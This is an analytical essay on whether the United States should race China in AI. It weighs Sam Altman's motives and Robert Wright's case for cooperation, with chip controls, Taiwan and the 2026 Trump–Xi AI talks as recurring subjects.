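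A position that goes against the company's interests is better evidence of whether it is sincere. If half of sincere hawks would take such a position but only one in ten opportunists would, an observer who started at even odds should become 83 percent confident of sincerity after seeing it. Altman could have taken such a position by refusing to seek money from the United Arab Emirates. Lehane did propose barring China from American AI systems, but the company would give up little by doing so because China already blocks ChatGPT.

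Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman privately told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". If Altman had no grounds for it, this is the strongest evidence that he used China as a tactic. But he was also raising the subject seven years before the op-ed, which is consistent with a lasting fear of China.

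OpenAI gives its own reasons. In *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane told FOX Business that the United States was ahead in talent and chips, but that China's authoritarian system had let it make very fast progress on energy. That would justify the request for power plants, but not the one about copyright. When the Intercept asked why a company founded to benefit all of humanity now talked of American dominance, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois declined to explain the change. According to *Whose National Security?* (2025), she did say that working closely with the American government was "critical to advancing our mission", because the United States was well placed to shape global norms for safe AI.

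Some people took the contest with China seriously when they were not lobbying anyone. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher, called the global race to AGI a "very risky gamble" after leaving OpenAI. In *Contain and verify*, Adler writes that while at OpenAI he thought "all the time" about what would happen if the United States built powerful AI before China. He concluded that getting there first would not be enough. Adler cannot vouch for Altman's motives, but his account suggests that the rivalry was more than a slogan inside the company. Wright (2025), in *OpenAI and the AI Arms Race*, interviewed Adler two weeks after publishing the ChatGPT test. They discussed what was driving the race, and one part of the conversation is titled "Dario Amodei's geopolitical naivete", which fits Wright's view of Amodei as mistaken but sincere.

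Wright also acknowledges that people who worry about AI safety "tend overwhelmingly to be China hawks", at least in supporting chip controls. His example is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and condemned Trump's decision to sell chips to China. People in this group often want stricter regulation of AI companies, so a plan to avoid regulation can't explain their views. Without accusing them of bad faith, Wright objects that the dangers they fear require close international cooperation, which they are unlikely to get while they put winning a struggle with China first.

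## Wright's case against a race between a US-led coalition and China

Altman's motives do not settle whether the United States should race China, since an opportunist can still recommend the right policy. Wright's objections to the race do not depend on those motives, and he published the main one a year before Altman's op-ed.

### Dangers that cross borders

In June 2023, in "The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution", Wright called for a change as large as the one George Kennan helped bring about in 1947 by arguing for containment of the Soviet Union, but he wanted the United States to move closer to its rival, China. He reasoned that governments will have to regulate AI jointly, with intrusive monitoring and frequent rule changes, and that a cold war makes both much harder. In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (2023), he asked whether AI, rather than "Cold War II", should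 be the organizing principle of American foreign policy.

Wright cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who hoped the United States and China would see that "we're all in the same boat". Hinton pointed to nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. But those two governments reached their agreements during the Cold War, which suggests that rivals can make such deals without first becoming friends. Wright answers that AI is harder to monitor than missiles and so requires more trust.

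A country could largely handle on its own some of the harms Wright listed in 2023, such as mass unemployment and nastier online politics. By April 2026 he had a better example of a problem that no country could handle alone in Anthropic's Mythos, which had found unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. In *The future arrived this week*, Wright (2026) pointed out that the best AI hacker was American that week but might be Chinese the next, and that no American law could prevent that. He also worried that a government that suspects its rival of already using such a tool may mistake an ambiguous failure for an attack and retaliate.

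When Wright discussed *The God Test* in June, he applied this to "But China!", shorthand for the argument that America cannot regulate or slow AI because China would win. In Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright*, he accepted that tense rivals can "walk and chew gum at the same time" and still make some deals, but he doubted that a few separate deals would be enough for long. Formal inspections would need support from what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge of another country that comes from trading, studying and working with it on good terms. The Sinica Podcast conversation addressed the fatalistic view that arms races are unstoppable, and contrasted cheetahs and gazelles with "the rival who can pick up the phone".

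Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Wright for Lawfare and now works at Anthropic, replied that even extreme China hawks would like to cooperate with China if they could, just as early Cold War strategists would have liked to get rid of all nuclear weapons. He thought the real question was whether any institution could stop one side from taking advantage of the other.

The practical difficulty, Nathan Labenz told Wright on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2024, is that nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Labenz also thought China could see much more of American AI than Americans could see of China's. He imagined the two countries jointly running an island in the Pacific, with its own reactor and no internet connection, where their researchers would work on safety. But each side would still suspect the other of secretly continuing to develop AI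 at home.

In the invented payoffs used earlier, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 4, and keeping the agreement is worth 3. If a government loses 2 points when caught cheating, and inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. That is less than 3 only if *p* is above one half. A government that shares Altman's fear of falling behind would want a much higher chance of detection, because punishing a rival for cheating might not restore the position it had lost.

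Wright replies that the odds depend on how the two countries get along. Americans could easily imagine such an arrangement with Britain, so he would start by improving relations with China. The United States would stop lecturing China about human rights and drop its human-rights sanctions, which he thinks mostly hurt the people they are meant to help. Xi Jinping would promise not to invade Taiwan, or stage threatening military displays around it, for the rest of the American president's term. The president would send Taiwan no more weapons and try to prevent visits like the one Nancy Pelosi made as Speaker of the House. Inspections and regular exchanges of data could follow. Wright said that if China refused, the United States would at least have tried.

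He admitted that the plan was vague. It also has a problem he noticed in other people's plans, which is that America gets a new president every four years and rarely sticks to a strategy. A promise about Taiwan that expires with a president's term is a weak basis for inspections that would have to continue for decades, and Taiwan would have gone without new weapons in the meantime.

Some evidence also suggests that bad relations were not the only obstacle. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 and said the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic when American officials raised it. Wright could blame the chip controls for souring the mood, but even with warmer relations, a government that does not believe in a danger has little reason to accept inspectors because of it.

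### Bargaining from a position of strength

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a plan that relies much less on trust. The coalition of democracies he proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" would secure a lead in AI, win over more and more of the world, and isolate its worst adversaries. Eventually those adversaries would be better off accepting the coalition's terms and agreeing to "give up competing with democracies" in return for a share of the benefits. A large lead would also make inspections less important, since a country that cheated would have more catching up to do before it became dangerous.

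Wright read this passage aloud to Labenz in frustration. Amodei does not explain what China would have to stop doing, and presumably it could still compete in selling cars. Labenz added that nobody had said whether the Chinese government would survive the deal, and that a government that suspects it won't has good reason to refuse. Wright also doubted that the United States could spend years holding China back and then persuade it that Americans were "nice guys".

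His more serious objection concerns the period before the lead is secure. He takes it from "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a third author, and he interviewed Hendrycks about the race in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. If both countries, which have nuclear weapons, believe that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will dominate the other, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to act before it is too late, perhaps with a military strike. This is so even if the belief is false. Amodei himself expects a lead of a few months to become enormous near that point, so by Wright's argument he should expect the last stage of the race to be very unstable.

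Labenz had just taken part in a war game set in 2027 in which the United States and China went to war, even though the AI systems in it were fairly benign. A war game's outcome depends heavily on what its designers and players assume, so this one illustrates Wright's fear without showing how likely it is.

Wright (2024) debated Dmitri Alperovitch in *The Case for (and against) Cold War II* the day before Altman's op-ed appeared. Alperovitch, a committed China hawk, co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and wrote *World on the Brink*. They argued over whether America's behaviour was more destabilizing than China's and whether "autocracy versus democracy" described the contest well. Alperovitch has since called the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China "a disaster", partly because of its effect on the military balance (ChinaTalk, *Trump to Sell H200s to China*). If he is right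 about that effect, each advanced chip sold also reduces the leverage that Amodei's coalition would need.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what China wants. Wright sees no good evidence that China wants to impose its system of government on other countries, and he suspects Americans of projecting their own habits onto it. He told Rozenshtein that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States had done so at least once per president on average. That record deserves more attention than it gets in Washington. But it comes from decades in which the United States was the stronger power, so it is a poor guide to how China would behave with a decisive lead in AI. It also leaves out Taiwan, which China does not consider another country. Wright does not want China to have such a lead either. He would like a balance in which neither side dominates, an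 outcome Altman rules out by saying there is "no third option."

### Chip controls and Taiwan

On 26 July 2024, the day after the op-ed appeared, Wright described how the chip controls could make war more likely. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A Chinese invasion would almost certainly put its factories out of action. The United States might destroy them, and if they survived, Western countries could stop maintaining their Dutch-made machines. When China bought its best chips from TSMC, an invasion would have cut off its own supply. Now that the controls deny China those chips, it has less to lose by invading, while the United States and its allies still have as much to lose.

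Wright told Labenz that the old arrangement resembled mutually assured destruction, and complained that he never heard foreign-policy experts discuss its loss. "You can't argue with the game theory here," he said. He is right about the direction of the effect, but the game theory does not give its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that China values taking Taiwan at 100 and puts its other losses from a war at 150. Losing TSMC's best chips would add 20. Without that 20, China would still lose more than it gained by invading. If the other losses were only 90, the 20 would determine whether invading was worthwhile. Wright mentioned sanctions and China's weak economy as reasons for it to hesitate. Labenz pointed out that Taiwan also makes many of the ordinary chips in cars and other goods, so an invasion would still disrupt supplies that matter to everyone.

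Labenz also relayed Zvi Mowshowitz's observation that if China's leaders believed what American AI executives believe about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, they would have good reason to wreck TSMC's factories at once. They haven't, so presumably they don't believe it. Wright thought that China was only starting to absorb the idea. Two years later Trump and Xi were discussing superintelligence in person, which makes this part of his worry more pressing than it was in 2024.

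Wright also relied on the Georgetown scholars who thought the controls were helping China's chip industry. They argued that the restrictions create demand for Chinese equipment, factories and AI chips, and that this demand funds research into better tools. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies had reported that China responded with larger subsidies for makers of advanced chips. This also matters for Taiwan, because if China made its own advanced chips, it would lose little if TSMC's factories shut down.

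Trump's decision to allow H200 sales was a partial test of whether selling China better chips would restore its old reason for restraint. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which was trying to build its own chips instead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if Wright was correct about the damage, lifting the controls might not undo it.

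Supporters of the controls argued in Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* (2025) that restricting China's access gives the United States "critical breathing room" to advance AI safely and set global norms. Paul Triolo, whom Wright had praised as the only expert he had found writing about the Taiwan problem, argued against the controls. According to Matthow's summary in her newsletter, Triolo said that China was already close behind, and his debate partner Susan Thornton warned that sidelining China could inflame tensions over Taiwan.

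Chinese developers would have less need to smuggle or rent chips if they had plenty of good ones at home, so their efforts to get around the controls are the best sign that the controls hurt. ChinaTalk's discussion of the H200 decision opened with an American operation that intercepted $160 million worth of smuggled goods. Labenz noted in 2024 that Chinese companies could legally rent American computing power in places such as Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this with rules covering overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent advanced chips.

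Bessent went further and said that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", but he was defending his own government's policy and gave no measurement. He was also talking about chips. Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to American ones, and in the summer of 2026 one downloadable Chinese model matched the best American models. The controls thus seem to have made computing power scarcer in China without giving the democracies the kind of lead that Amodei wants to bargain with. Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese models kept up partly because of rented chips. If so, the gap between the models should widen now that new rules have made renting harder, but those rules are only a few weeks old.

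Wright's argument about Taiwan still holds even if the gap does widen, because China will either have few advanced chips to lose, if the controls succeed, or have chips of its own, if they backfire.

### Time to adapt

Wright also objects to the speed of AI development. In October 2024 he argued in the NonZero Newsletter that slowing AI "by even a little" would give people valuable time to adapt and researchers more time to work on safety. He therefore proposed modest measures that stopped short of a pause. He opposed subsidies, which he thought any project of the kind Altman was proposing to the White House would almost certainly involve, and he wanted to tax data-centre power and spend the revenue on climate change or AI safety.

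The tax was also a response to the companies' promises about green energy. Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen by nearly 50 percent since 2019, mainly because of AI. Wright argued that a data centre using clean power often takes power that somebody else would have used.

By 2026 Wright was putting more weight on how many changes AI would bring at once. He told Rozenshtein that it would disrupt jobs, friendships, romances, family life and national security. Even if everyone who lost a job found another, many people would be looking for work at the same time. When AI companies complain that a regulation would slow them down, he would like people to answer that this is one of its merits.

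A supporter of Altman's coalition would object that an American tax slows only American companies. How much that matters depends on the size of the lead. If the United States is six months ahead and a tax slows its progress by 10 percent while China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and lasts five years. It might last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American successes and would have less to imitate if American progress slowed. Labenz noted that DeepSeek released a model imitating o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about nine weeks after OpenAI announced it.

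A small tax would not hand the race to China, but it would give society only about five extra weeks a year to adapt. A delay long enough to make a real difference would use up the lead much faster unless China slowed down too, which is why an agreement would be needed. Wright did suggest that China might want to go slowly anyway, because an authoritarian government has a strong interest in stability. He added that China could end up with the more stable society and win that way, though he did not treat this as a major concern.

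### The talks of 2026 and the "third option"

In April 2026 Wright complained that the US and China were making no serious effort to address AI together. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing that May but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments later planned official talks devoted to AI for mid-September, the first since Trump returned to office, with Bessent leading the American side (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

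The two governments had plenty of ideas to discuss. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to consider controlling the speed of AI development, which would have been a real third option. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warned that strategic competition might overshadow the dialogue unless both governments matched their policies to their stated aims.

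Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House described both in three sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces beside the Chinese version. The dialogue exists "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither passage mentions limits, inspections or the pace of development. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses "AI".

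The incident channel could help reduce the danger Wright described in April, that one government might mistake an accident for an attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

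The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows the limits of the agreement. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not define "major", and neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). President Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer commitment in 2024, when they jointly stated that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

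These talks count against Altman's claim that there is "no third option" only if he meant that rivals cannot cooperate at all, and his op-ed called for dialogue with China. In effect, Washington has adopted his approach of competing with China while holding some talks. Nothing the two governments have announced limits what either may build. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

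The talks complicate Wright's argument too, because the two governments agreed to all this while the United States was tightening its chip controls, most recently three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Hostility evidently does not prevent every agreement. But neither government has yet had to let the other's inspectors into a data centre, which is the kind of cooperation Wright thinks a cold war makes difficult.
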